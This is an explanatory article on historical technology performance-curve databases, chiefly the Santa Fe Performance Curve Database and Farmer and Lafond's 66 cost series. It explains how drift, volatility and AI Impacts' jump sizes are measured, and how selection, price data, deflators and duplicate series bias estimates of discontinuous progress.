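# What historical technology databases contain and how their biases affect measured jumps in progress

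## What technology databases record and how a jump is measured

A technology database is a collection of measurements showing how much a technology cost, or how well it worked, in different years. One entry might hold the yearly price of a transistor over several decades, and another the world airspeed record each time a pilot broke it. Researchers first assembled such figures mainly to forecast costs. Some people who study artificial intelligence now use them to study how often technologies have jumped, meaning that they suddenly improved by far more than their earlier progress suggested. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls such a jump a discontinuity.

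The frequency of past jumps matters because people disagree about whether AI will advance abruptly. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts argues that a jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so the case for preparing for that outcome rests partly on how likely a jump is. Past technologies supply a starting estimate, which evidence about AI itself can raise or lower. But the estimate depends heavily on which series researchers collect. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rate as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The researchers who built the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database took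 whatever cost series they could find, so there is no reason to expect the two collections to give the same rate.

### Performance curves, unit cost and functional performance

A series is a set of dated values of one metric for one technology, and a plot of it is a performance curve. The idea goes back to T. P. Wright, who showed in 1936 that the cost of building an airplane in the United States fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Later writers called such plots learning curves, progress functions or experience curves, depending partly on whether they covered a single firm or a whole industry. In *Dynamics of technological development in the energy sector*, Farmer and Trancik introduced "performance curve" as a general term that also covers metrics other than cost. The horizontal axis can show cumulative production, as in Wright's work, or time,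 which is needed to measure a jump in years.

Most of the series in the Santa Fe collection track unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit of a product. Solar modules are a good example because a watt of generating capacity is much the same thing in any decade. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the price of a watt fell from $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, to $0.82 in 2013, a drop by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation.

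Functional performance is how well a technology does its job in physical terms. One metric is the amount of information a storage device holds per unit of volume. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) analysed this metric across punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks, using figures from earlier work by Koh and Magee. The figures form a record series, which keeps only values better than every earlier one.

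A technology can jump on one kind of metric and not on the other. Nuclear weapons abruptly multiplied the energy released per kilogram of explosive, for example, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosive energy cheaper. The Santa Fe data mostly record unit cost, for practical reasons. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) note that no single number captures a computer's performance, since computers differ in speed, storage capacity, size and price. They chose unit cost because it applies to many different technologies, and they accepted that the unit itself may change. A transistor in a modern chip, for example, is a different object from the separate component of the 1960s.

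### Log change, drift and volatility

Suppose a kilogram of some plastic costs $100 in the first year and then $90, $85, $70 and $65 in the following years, adjusted for inflation. Differences in dollars are a poor measure of progress because a $10 saving is a tenth of the cost at $100 but half of it at $20. Researchers therefore use the log change, which is the difference between the natural logarithms of two successive values. Halving the cost gives a log change of −0.693, whether from $100 to $50 or from $2 to $1.

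| Year | Cost per kilogram | Log change | Log change minus drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | | |
| 2 | $90 | −0.105 | +0.002 |
| 3 | $85 | −0.057 | +0.051 |
| 4 | $70 | −0.194 | −0.086 |
| 5 | $65 | −0.074 | +0.034 |

The drift, written μ, is the average yearly log change. The four changes add up to −0.431 before rounding, so μ = −0.431 / 4 = −0.108, which means cost fell by about 10% a year on average. The sum of the log changes equals the logarithm of the last cost minus the logarithm of the first, so an unusual cost shifts the drift only if it occurs in the first or last year.

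The volatility, written K, is the standard deviation of the log changes around the drift. The squares of the four numbers in the last column add up to 0.0112. Dividing by three, which is one fewer than the number of changes, and taking the square root gives K = 0.061. The invented plastic is a fairly ordinary product by these measures. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.06 for acrylic fiber.

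Both quantities come from a simple model of how costs move. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where n is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The older practice was to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat every departure from it as temporary. In a random walk the shocks accumulate, so if a new process cuts the cost sharply one year, the forecast for the following year starts from the new, lower cost. Farmer and Lafond found that this gives better forecasts on average, especially over short horizons. They also looked for heavy tails, that is, for extreme shocks more often than a normal distribution allows, and found little evidence of them in the forecast errors.

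Drift and volatility vary widely between technologies. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24 for the transistor, −0.84 and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, and −0.02 and 0.08 for primary aluminum. In general, the faster a technology improves, the more its yearly changes vary. Aluminum is an exception that matters somewhat for counting jumps, because its volatility is about four times the size of its drift.

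### Jump size in years

A log change measures how much a technology improved, but not whether the improvement was surprising. To measure that, AI Impacts expresses the size of a jump in years. It takes the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress and subtracts the number of years that actually passed.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example with a linear trend. A metric has been rising by two units a year and is now at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

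For an exponential trend, in which progress is a constant percentage each year, the same reasoning gives

D = Δy/g − Δt

where D is the jump size in years, Δy the improvement since the last observation on the log scale, g the earlier yearly rate of improvement on that scale, and Δt the number of years between the two observations. For a cost series, g is the drift with its sign reversed. If the invented plastic drops from $65 to $15 in the sixth year, Δy is ln(65/15) = 1.466. Dividing by 0.108 gives 13.6 years of progress, and subtracting the one year that passed leaves a jump of 12.6 years.

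The subtraction at the end keeps delayed progress from counting as a jump. If a metric doesn't improve for a century and then makes a hundred years' worth of expected progress at once, D is zero. If a metric has no earlier progress, g is zero and the formula would give an infinite jump. Every new metric begins this way, as when the number of scooters of some brand goes from none to one, so AI Impacts treats these beginnings separately.

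AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. Whether a jump counts as large tends to depend as much on how slow the earlier trend was as on how big the improvement was. The invented plastic was already getting about 10% cheaper every year, so its cost would have to fall 53,000-fold within one year, from $65 to about a tenth of a cent, to make a large jump. In a series that had been improving by 1% a year, a fall of less than threefold would be enough.

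A moderate jump, one of ten years, can be ordinary noise in a technology that improves slowly relative to its volatility, and close to impossible in one that improves quickly relative to it. Suppose the price of a transistor and the price of aluminum each halve within a year. With Farmer and Lafond's drifts, the transistor is then less than half a year ahead of its trend, and aluminum is about 34 years ahead. For a moderate jump in one year, the price of aluminum has to fall only 0.20 further than its trend on the log scale, or two and a half times its volatility. If its shocks follow a normal distribution, that will happen by chance about once in 160 years. The price of a transistor would have to fall 5.0 further than its trend, some 21 times its volatility.

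The formula for D has no term for volatility. To account for noise, a researcher at AI Impacts judges whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and the jump is called robust if it did. A new point that misses a line drawn through a few scattered observations would fail this test, however many years the formula gave it, because such a miss is not very surprising. Grace (2020) counted ten events in AI Impacts' cases that produced jumps both large and robust. The test is reasonable but subjective, and another researcher might judge some jumps differently.

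Choosing the trend, an earlier step, also takes judgment and affects the size of the jump. AI Impacts generally treats a trend as either linear or exponential, leans toward exponential when the data are ambiguous, and uses a straight line when the curve does not bend upward. If the metric in the example above had been growing by a third of a percent a year instead of by two units a year, the move from 600 to 800 would be a jump of about 81 years instead of 95. The difference can be much larger in real cases. AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

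The researcher must also choose which period of history sets the earlier rate. AI Impacts uses the average progress between the first and last points of a chosen period, so its rates depend on those two points, as a drift does. When progress speeds up, AI Impacts keeps the earlier rate after one surprising point but generally switches to the faster rate after two in a row. After the switch, progress at the faster rate no longer counts as a jump.

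### The origin of the Santa Fe database and the other collections

The Performance Curve Database grew out of an observation by Farmer and Trancik, both then at the Santa Fe Institute. Hundreds of papers had studied how technologies improve, but nobody had systematically gathered the data and tested how well performance curves predict that improvement. In 2007 the National Science Foundation gave them, the economist W. Brian Arthur and others a grant for a project on modeling technological evolution, according to the National Academies' *Lists of SciSIP Awards, 2007 through 2013*.

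A working data set existed by June 2009, when Farmer (2009) presented joint work with Béla Nagy and Jessika Trancik in the lecture slides *Patterns of technological evolution*. They tested forecasting formulas on 17 series, including transistors, several chemicals, solar power and wind turbines. In April 2011, Nagy and colleagues directed readers to a web version where anyone could plot or download the information technology series from Koh and Magee. A 2013 paper by Nagy and colleagues presented cost and production data for 62 technologies, which they described as the largest database of its kind.

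Its purpose throughout was forecasting. In a seminar abstract, Nagy wrote that better forecasts would help corporate strategies, industry roadmaps and government policies. In keeping with this purpose, the 2013 data set required each series to keep the same functional unit and to include both cost and production for at least ten years, with no missing years. The ban on missing years helps when counting jumps, because every log change then covers exactly one year. The ten-year minimum is less helpful, because it allows short series that leave little history for establishing a trend before a jump and little time for a rare event to occur.

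Farmer and Lafond later combined the Santa Fe data with a few other sources to make a set of 66 cost series, and Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) is a public copy of it. Several other collections come up in arguments about jumps:

- Magee and colleagues estimated improvement rates for 28 technological domains from 71 metrics, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017).
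- *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses patents to estimate a rate for each of 1,757 domains, which gives much wider coverage but no dated measurements of performance in which a jump could appear.
- AI Impacts assembled 38 trends from 21 case studies, most of them chosen because a jump seemed likely.
- *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a separate list of technologies and tries to estimate how common jumps are overall.

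Researchers at the University of Oxford have continued to work on cost series, and Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of models for performance curves. INET Oxford, the institute where Farmer and Lafond work, is planning a new public data resource with Our World in Data. It will cover the energy transition and AI, including how quickly AI systems improve and how fast their use spreads.

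## Listing the technologies, sectors and years in the Santa Fe database

The Performance Curve Database has no fixed list of contents. Between 2011 and 2017, its builders and their colleagues published several selections of series, which differ in size and in their conditions for including a technology. Anyone using or judging a jump rate from the Santa Fe data needs to know which selection it came from.

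### Versions of the data

In 2011 the website offered the six information technology series that Koh and Magee had compiled. They cover storage per unit volume, bandwidth and calculations per second, plus a version of each that takes cost into account. According to Nagy and colleagues, five of the six reach back to the nineteenth century, although many years have no data.

The 62 cost and production series that Nagy and colleagues used in 2013 span 10 to 39 years. The longest cover primary aluminum, primary magnesium, the transistor and DRAM (the main working memory of computers). One series is labeled Photovoltaics2, which suggests that some technologies had more than one series.

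Farmer and Lafond needed only cost data, and they removed series that were too similar to one another. At least seven of their 66 series can't have been in the 2013 set of 62 in the same form: five have fewer than ten yearly values, milk has 79, and DNA sequencing has no production data. Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 series whose improvement was not statistically significant and tested their forecasts on the other 53.

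Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) again needed production figures for *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They started from the 53 technologies and removed DNA sequencing, which lacked production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. That leaves 51, but their list doesn't quite match those 51. It includes ethylene glycol, which is not among Farmer and Lafond's 66, and omits concentrating solar power, which is. Some series also differ in length. Their photovoltaics series has 41 yearly values, compared with 34 in Farmer and Lafond's.

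| Version | Series | Contents | Length of series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues, 2011 | 6 | Information technology performance | Irregular dates, mostly from the 1800s on |
| Nagy and colleagues, 2013 | 62 | Cost and production | 10 to 39 years |
| Farmer and Lafond, full set | 66 | Cost | 8 to 79 yearly values |
| Farmer and Lafond, improving technologies | 53 | Cost | 8 to 79 yearly values |
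| Lafond and colleagues | 51 | Cost and production | 8 to 78 yearly values |

The set of 66 is the most useful for counting jumps because Farmer and Lafond list every series with its length, drift and volatility, and the data are still easy to get.

### The 66 technologies by sector

Chemicals make up about two-thirds of the 66 series and nearly three-quarters of the 53. The last column of this table counts yearly log changes, and each series has one fewer of these than it has yearly values.

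| Sector | All series | Improving series | Yearly changes in the improving series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 43 | 39 | 574 |
| Energy | 10 | 4 | 102 |
| Hardware | 4 | 4 | 104 |
| Food | 4 | 2 | 95 |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 3 | 62 |
| Genomics | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 66 | 53 | 949 |

The full list follows, with the number of yearly values after each name. Farmer and Lafond classify metals and plastics as chemicals, but the table separates them.

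| Group | Among the 53 improving series | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Metals | Primary aluminum (40), primary magnesium (40), titanium sponge (19), aluminum (17), sodium (16) | Magnesium (19) |
| Plastics, fibers and rubber | Polystyrene (26), polyvinylchloride (23), low-density polyethylene (two series, 17 and 15), high-density polyethylene (15), acrylic fiber (13), polyester fiber (13), neoprene rubber (13), polypropylene (10) | None |
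| Other chemicals | Pentaerythritol (21), ethanolamine (18), phthalic anhydride (18), benzene (17), cyclohexane (17), methanol (16), sodium chlorate (15), styrene (15), acrylonitrile (14), bisphenol A (14), maleic anhydride (14), phenol (14), ammonia (13), ethylene (13), vinyl acetate (13), aniline (12), paraxylene (12), urea (12), caprolactam (11), formaldehyde (11), vinyl chloride (11), carbon black (9), isopropyl alcohol (9), titanium dioxide (9), sorbitol (8) | Hydrofluoric acid (11), carbon disulfide (10), sodium hydrosulfite (9) |
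| Energy | Photovoltaics (34), concentrating solar power (26), geothermal electricity (26), Danish wind turbines (20) | Brazilian ethanol (25), crude oil (23), motor gasoline (23), nuclear electricity (20), onshore gas pipelines (14), combined-cycle gas power (10) |
| Hardware | Transistor (38), DRAM (37), hard disk drive (20), laser diode (13) | None |
| Food | US milk (79), Japanese beer (18) | Refined cane sugar (34), US corn (34) |
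| Consumer goods | Electric range (22), monochrome television (22), US automotive (21) | Free-standing gas range (22) |
| Genomics | DNA sequencing (13) | None |

Farmer and Lafond write that when they had two data sets for one technology they kept only one, but a few pairs seem to remain. Low-density polyethylene appears twice under slightly different names, and aluminum and magnesium each appear both with and without the word "primary". If both series in a pair cover the same years, a sudden fall in cost would count as two jumps. The choice of series can also determine whether a technology stays in the analysis. The cost of primary magnesium fell by about 4% a year and that series stayed in, while the shorter magnesium series had almost no trend and dropped out.

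Among the 39 improving chemical series, even those for different chemicals are not fully independent. Manufacturers turn ethylene into polyethylene, vinyl chloride into polyvinylchloride, styrene into polystyrene and acrylonitrile into acrylic fiber. A cheaper way to make ethylene could therefore lower several of these costs within a few years. This weakens an argument Nagy and colleagues make for pooling the data, that the biases in many independent series should be random and largely cancel out.

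The database lacks several kinds of technology that people have in mind when they talk about jumps. It contains no weapons, software or medical treatments, although it includes DNA sequencing, a tool of medical research. It also has no aircraft, ships or trains, and no data on the speed of any vehicle. Many of the series cover materials, but they track cost, not strength or heat resistance. These data could not show a jump like the one nuclear weapons made in energy per kilogram, or the one the *Great Eastern* made in ship size.

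### Series lengths and dates

The 53 improving series contain 1,002 yearly values. The first value in each has no predecessor, which leaves 949 yearly changes. Adding the 13 dropped series brings the totals to 1,256 values and 1,190 changes.

Most of the 53 series are short, with a median length of 15 yearly values. Eleven series have 8 to 12 values, 22 have 13 to 17, and 14 have 18 to 26. The six longer series are photovoltaics, DRAM, the transistor, primary aluminum, primary magnesium and milk.

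If a researcher uses the first five yearly changes in each series to establish its trend, 684 of the 949 remain. Using the first ten is safer but leaves only 429, and eight series then have no changes left. So a rate described as based on about 950 yearly changes may rest on fewer than half of them.

The values run from 1929 to 2013, according to Our World in Data, but the sectors cover different parts of that period. The chemical data end abruptly because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The data for photovoltaics run from 1980 to 2013, and those for DNA sequencing from 2001 to 2013. A jump rate pooled from all 53 series therefore mainly reflects chemicals and metals in the mid-twentieth century, and the most recent decades are covered by only a few series.

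### The weight of long series

The number of yearly changes in a series grows in proportion to its length, but the number of forecasts a researcher can test on it grows roughly with the square of its length. Farmer and Lafond estimated drift and volatility from the five most recent changes, forecast every later year in the series, then moved forward a year and did it again. For a series with T yearly values and a window of m changes, the number of forecasts is

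(T − m − 1)(T − m) / 2

With m = 5, the 8 values for sorbitol allow 3 forecasts, and a median series of 15 values allows 45. The 79 values for milk allow 2,701, which is a third of all 8,212 forecasts and almost as many as the 2,925 from the 39 chemical series combined. The six longest series supply 65% of the forecasts but only 28% of the yearly changes.

Farmer and Lafond limited most of their analysis to forecasts of up to 20 years, which reduces milk's share to 1,270 out of 6,391, or 20%. They also found that their results stay qualitatively the same when every technology has equal weight. When they removed about half the technologies at random, 10,000 times, the forecast errors grew with time in much the same way. This second test suggests that the results don't depend much on any one series. It is a weak test of the effect of missing kinds of technology, since a random half of a set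 made up mostly of chemicals is usually still mostly chemicals.

The weighting matters here because Farmer and Lafond's finding of little evidence for heavy tails comes from these pooled forecast errors. Extreme shocks are close to what a jump is, but the thousands of errors are not independent observations, because the forecasts overlap and one bad year affects many of them. Farmer and Lafond handled the overlap by simulating artificial data sets of the same shape and comparing the real errors with the simulated ones. The 2013 paper by Nagy and colleagues also draws many errors from few series. They fitted their statistical model to 37,745 forecast errors, 7,549 from each of five forecasting formulas, all based on 62 series. For a jump rate, the better denominator is the number of yearly changes with enough history before them.

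### Drift and volatility across the series

Improvement rates in the 53 series fall into two groups. In 48 series, the drift is between −0.01 and −0.12, so costs fell by between 1% and 11% a year. The other five, which are the four hardware series and DNA sequencing, have drifts from −0.36 to −0.84.

The table gives six examples. The standard error shows how precisely the data determine the drift. It equals the volatility divided by the square root of the number of yearly changes. The last column gives the volatility that Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, described below, predicts from the drift.

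| Technology | Yearly values | Drift (μ) | Standard error of drift | Volatility (K) | Volatility on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Transistor | 38 | −0.50 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| DRAM | 37 | −0.45 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Photovoltaics | 34 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Primary aluminum | 40 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Milk | 79 | −0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

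(The milk series tracks a measure of performance instead of a cost, as Lafond and colleagues note.)

To measure how closely volatility rises with the speed of improvement, Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the 53 technologies:

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility (R² = 0.87), and the standard error of the slope is 0.04. The five fast series have a strong influence on a line like this, because they lie so far from all the others. Farmer and Lafond also fitted the logarithms of the two quantities, which spreads the slow series out and reduces that influence. The relation is then

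K = 0.51 × (−μ)^0.72

with an R² of 0.73. It is weaker but clearly still there. They know of no reason to have expected it. One possibility they mention is that investors in technology face a trade-off between risk and return, and another is that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

To get ten years ahead of its trend in a single year, a technology has to beat that year's expected progress by ten times its drift. For a technology whose volatility lies on the fitted line, this is 5.7 times the volatility if it improves by 2% a year, about 10 times if it improves by 10% a year, and never more than about 13 times. Normally distributed shocks of that size would practically never occur in 949 yearly changes. Ordinary noise can therefore produce a moderate jump only in a series whose volatility is well above the line, such as primary aluminum, where it is about twice the fitted value.

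DNA sequencing improved the fastest of the 53 technologies, so even an exceptional year would produce only a small jump. If its cost beat the trend by two volatilities in one year, it would fall by a factor of 12. People in the field would consider that revolutionary, but it would count as a jump of only two years.

Slow technologies have the opposite problem. A small error in the drift greatly changes the size of a jump, so any jump size in a slow series needs a wide margin of error. Primary aluminum has 39 yearly changes, more than almost any other series, but the standard error of its drift is still more than half the drift itself. Halving its price counts as a 34-year jump at the estimated drift. That would fall to 20 years if the true drift were one standard error faster, or rise to about 95 years, close to the threshold for a large jump, if it were one standard error slower.

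In a short series, a single value can change both the drift and the volatility considerably. Farmer and Lafond's series for laser diodes has 13 values, with a drift of −0.36 and a volatility of 0.29. Lafond and colleagues, who removed years without production data from some of their series, have 12 values for the same product, with a drift of −0.29 and a volatility of 0.20. If the other values are the same, the missing one accounts for a fall of about two-thirds in one year. That would be by far the most abrupt change in the series, although it amounts to a jump of less than three years at the average rate of the remaining years. Selecting data for unrelated reasons can apparently remove the changes that a study of jumps is meant to find.

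### Where to get the data in 2026

The papers published between 2011 and 2017 direct readers to the database's website at the Santa Fe Institute. It is unclear whether that site still works. The dependable source is the copy of Farmer and Lafond's 66 series at Our World in Data, which publishes free research data. That page, *costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2026), was archived on March 4, 2026.

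The page lists its last update as December 2023, but the values end in 2013. Our World in Data lets anyone reuse its own work with attribution, while data from other producers are subject to those producers' terms.

Units differ between series. The copy of the notes on the data platform Baselight lists urea and vinyl chloride in 1966 dollars per pound and Danish wind turbines in kroner per kilowatt. These differences don't affect drift, volatility or jump size, which depend only on proportional changes, but they prevent comparisons of cost levels between technologies.

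The copy covers costs but omits the production figures that made up the other half of the 2013 version. Researchers who need the production figures can start with the 2013 paper's supplement, in which Nagy and colleagues describe each of the 62 data sets. Our World in Data also has a separate chart, *Cost of generating electricity (new capacity) using photovoltaic cells in the US*, which credits Nemet and the 2013 paper. Readers can download its values as a spreadsheet, and an archived copy dates from May 2026.

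No enlarged edition of the Performance Curve Database seems to exist. The bibliography of Lafond's review shows that the group has since studied whether demand drove costs down during World War II, made forecasts for the energy transition, and started papers, still unfinished, on how technologies spread and on the cost of renewable energy in individual countries. The closest thing to a successor is INET Oxford's planned resource on energy and AI, which would do little to fill the gaps in weapons, transport or medicine.

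## Tracing the series to their sources

Nagy and colleagues took all the prices in the Santa Fe database from research articles, government reports and market research, and some of those publications had taken them from elsewhere. To find out whether a sudden fall in a series really happened, a researcher has to trace the prices back to whoever first recorded them.

Tracing a series starts with the appendix in which Farmer and Lafond list their sources. They name ten publications, along with "personal communications" that outsiders cannot trace, and give separate sources for photovoltaics, nuclear power and DNA sequencing. But they don't match the ten publications to individual series, and they leave out the 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that they credit elsewhere in the paper for the chemical data. For series in the 2013 data set, the supplement by Nagy and colleagues is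 the best guide. For the rest, the units can help identify the source, because a compiler tends to convert every series to one base year and later users rarely change it. Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies* (2023) lists the units for all 66 series.

### Chemicals, metals and household goods

Forty-nine of the 66 series fall into two groups by unit. Thirty-four, all chemicals or metals, are in 1966 dollars per pound. Another 15 are in 1958 dollars: nine chemicals and metals, plus crude oil, gasoline, cane sugar, monochrome televisions and two kinds of kitchen range. Each group probably comes from a single compilation.

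The 1958-dollar series are consistent with the BCG book as their source. BCG, a strategy consultancy, published experience curves to persuade companies that the producer with the most accumulated output would have the lowest costs. It wanted examples from many industries, which would explain why plastics appear alongside kitchen ranges, and 1958 was the base year of the US national accounts at the time. The figures are probably prices, because an outside firm is unlikely to have obtained the production costs of whole industries. Baudin (2011), in *Learning or experience curves*, also recalls that BCG's founder, Bruce Henderson, studied the prices of industrial products, including the Ford Model T from 1908 to 1927, but this is weak evidence because Baudin is a consultant writing from memory.

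The 1966-dollar series seem more likely to come from the economist Marvin Lieberman. *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1984) used data on 37 chemical products to test ideas about learning and how industries set prices, so these figures are probably prices too. If the match is right, the BCG book directly explains the end dates of nine of the 43 chemical and metal series, and the other 34 end where Lieberman's data end. A researcher can test this by comparing the last year of each series in the Our World in Data copy with the years in Lieberman's article.

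BCG and Lieberman probably took their prices from earlier sources. The organic chemical prices may plausibly have come from the U.S. Tariff Commission, a federal agency that reported every year on American production and sales of synthetic organic chemicals. Its reports have chapters on plastics, elastomers and chemical intermediates, which cover many of the products in the database. This link is unconfirmed, and the metal prices must have come from somewhere else.

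Even without the original records, a researcher can sometimes check a series against an outside source. In a trade article from the early 1970s, Keane, Stobaugh and Townsend, of Harvard's business school, wrote that American production of vinyl chloride grew by 14% a year during the 1960s while its average selling price fell from 10 cents a pound to about 4.5 cents. On the log scale, that production growth is 0.131 a year, close to the 0.136 that Lafond and colleagues estimate from the database. The prices match less closely. If the fall took ten years, it averaged 0.080 a year before adjusting for inflation. General prices in the United States were rising by 2% or 3% a year, so the inflation-adjusted fall should have been about 0.10 or 0.11 a year, but Lafond and colleagues have 0.083. The two sources may cover slightly different years, or the compiler may have used a price index that rose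 more slowly than general prices.

### Energy, electronics and DNA sequencing

Much of the energy data comes from academics who wanted to help governments and modelers predict what energy technologies would cost. McDonald and Schrattenholzer gathered cost and production figures from earlier publications for *Learning rates for energy technologies* (2001), so that long-term energy models could use realistic rates of improvement. By the time a series from their article reaches the Our World in Data spreadsheet, at least three groups have copied it.

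Neij and colleagues (2003), at Lund University in Sweden, studied wind turbine prices to see whether experience curves could help judge energy policies. Their study is the likely source of the Danish wind series. Several of the other publications can each be matched to a single technology by subject. Colpier and Cornland (2002) wrote about combined-cycle gas power, Goldemberg and colleagues (2004) about Brazilian ethanol, and Zhao (1999) about gas pipelines.

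The source of the photovoltaics series has changed. Nemet (2006) collected figures on solar modules to work out which factors had made them cheaper, and one of the solar series in the 2013 version probably uses his data. Farmer and Lafond instead used public releases from three market research firms that track the solar business for paying clients: Strategies Unlimited, Navigant and SPV Market Research. The firms' figures are average selling prices, which can fall when buyers switch to cheaper manufacturers, even if no manufacturer has changed its price.

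For nuclear power, Farmer and Lafond cite Koomey and Hultman (2007), who reconstructed what individual American reactors had cost, and Cooper (2009), who argued that new reactors would be a poor investment. Farmer and Lafond's chart of nuclear power shows Cooper's figures for the cost of electricity per kilowatt-hour, but the nuclear series among the 66 is in 2004 dollars per watt of capacity, so it measures construction cost. A jump in one may not appear in the other. The chart also dates each plant's cost to the year the plant began operating, often many years after construction started. If the series does the same, some of its yearly changes reflect which plants opened that year.

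The sequencing data are also costs. Wetterstrand, at the National Human Genome Research Institute, published the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at laboratories the institute funded, mainly so that the institute could track its own program's progress. These data are unusually close to a first-hand record, and Farmer and Lafond only had to choose one month from each year and adjust for inflation. The transistor series, by contrast, probably comes from average prices that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, published in 2006.

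### Prices that stand in for costs

Farmer and Lafond wrote that most of their data are costs and only a few are prices. Two years later, Lafond and colleagues wrote that unit costs are often unavailable, in which case the data are prices. Judging by the sources, the later description seems closer to the truth, since BCG, Lieberman and the solar market firms all appear to have worked with prices.

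A price equals the cost multiplied by a markup, so

log change in price = log change in cost + log change in markup

If the markup is steady, price and cost have the same drift and the same jumps. But companies often change their markups. BCG described how the leading producer of a new product keeps its price high while its costs fall, until competitors force the price down. For example, if cost falls by 0.07 a year on the log scale while price falls by only 0.02, the markup grows by 0.30 in six years. If competition removes that extra markup in the seventh year, the price falls by 0.37 that year, or about 31%. By the formula for jump size, this is a 17.5-year jump in price, even though cost fell at the same rate throughout.

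This probably matters for the chemical series. Lieberman found that market concentration, the degree to which a few firms dominate a market, strongly influenced how flexible prices were. Two chemicals with identical cost histories could therefore have quite different price histories.

True costs are available, but usually from one company at a time. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied 221 specialty chemicals in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (2000), using the internal cost records of one large producer. They could also ask the staff why a cost had fallen, which a price series can't explain. The products whose costs fell most consistently with experience were ones the company had singled out for particular projects, especially research on the production process. But one company's costs may not show a jump that a competitor made, even though an industry-wide price eventually would.

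### Deflators, currencies and copying errors

The choice of base year has no effect on log changes. The choice of deflator, the price index used to remove inflation, can affect them substantially, because the compiler subtracts the deflator's log change from the product's every year. Using an index that rises by 3% a year instead of one that rises by 2% shifts the drift by about 0.01. That is tiny compared with the drift of DNA sequencing, which Farmer and Lafond adjusted with the US GDP deflator, but it is half the drift of primary aluminum.

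Some series may not have been adjusted for inflation. Baselight gives no base year for laser diodes (in yen), Danish wind turbines (in kroner), concentrating solar power (in US cents) or onshore gas pipelines (in dollars), although the labels may be incomplete. If the wind turbine prices still include inflation of 2.5% a year, removing it would change the drift from −0.038 to −0.063. A halving of the recorded price in one year would then count as a jump of about 10 years instead of about 17.

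The mixture of currencies, though untidy, keeps exchange-rate movements from distorting the series. The yen gained about 40% against the dollar between 1985 and 1986. If a compiler had converted Japanese prices to dollars at each year's exchange rate, a product with a constant yen price would have appeared to become about 40% more expensive, and a later fall in the yen would have looked like technical progress. When a series gives dollar prices for a product made and sold elsewhere, it's worth checking when the prices were converted.

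Copying also introduces ordinary mistakes. If a publication prints only a graph, the next compiler has to read the values off it. On a logarithmic axis where a factor of ten takes up five centimeters, misplacing a point by one millimeter changes its value by about 5%, which is as large as the typical annual volatility for many of the chemicals.

An error in a single value produces two wrong log changes, one in each direction. If a database lists the price of primary aluminum 20% too low for one year, the series shows a jump of about 11 years of progress, then an equally abrupt rise in price. A jump that reverses the next year may therefore be an error, although a brief price war could produce the same pattern. An error in the last year of a series is harder to catch because there is no later value to compare it with.

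### The apparent duplicates

This table compares the three pairs of series that seem to cover the same product. The production growth figures come from Lafond and colleagues, whose only magnesium series was the primary one.

| Series | Dollars of | Yearly values | Drift | Volatility | Yearly log growth of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-density polyethylene | 1958 | 17 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
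| Polyethylene LD | 1966 | 15 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Primary aluminum | 1958 | 40 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Aluminum | 1966 | 17 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Primary magnesium | 1958 | 40 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Magnesium | 1966 | 19 | 0.00 | 0.04 | |

Every pair has one series in 1958 dollars and one in 1966 dollars. The simplest explanation is that two compilers covered the same product and both versions entered the database. Lafond and colleagues tried to remove series that were too similar, but they kept both polyethylene series and both aluminum series.

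The pairs aren't exact copies. Primary aluminum is made from ore rather than recycled scrap, so the two aluminum series might describe slightly different products. The polyethylene series probably cover different years, since their growth rates are far apart and production of a new plastic tends to grow fastest at the beginning. A researcher can check for duplicates by lining up each pair by year and comparing the log changes in the years they share. If these are nearly the same, both series record the same price, and the longer one should stay. Dropping the shorter polyethylene and aluminum series from the 53 improving technologies would reduce the 949 yearly changes to 919. That would barely affect the denominator of a jump rate, but counting one jump twice could matter a great deal when there are only a few jumps.

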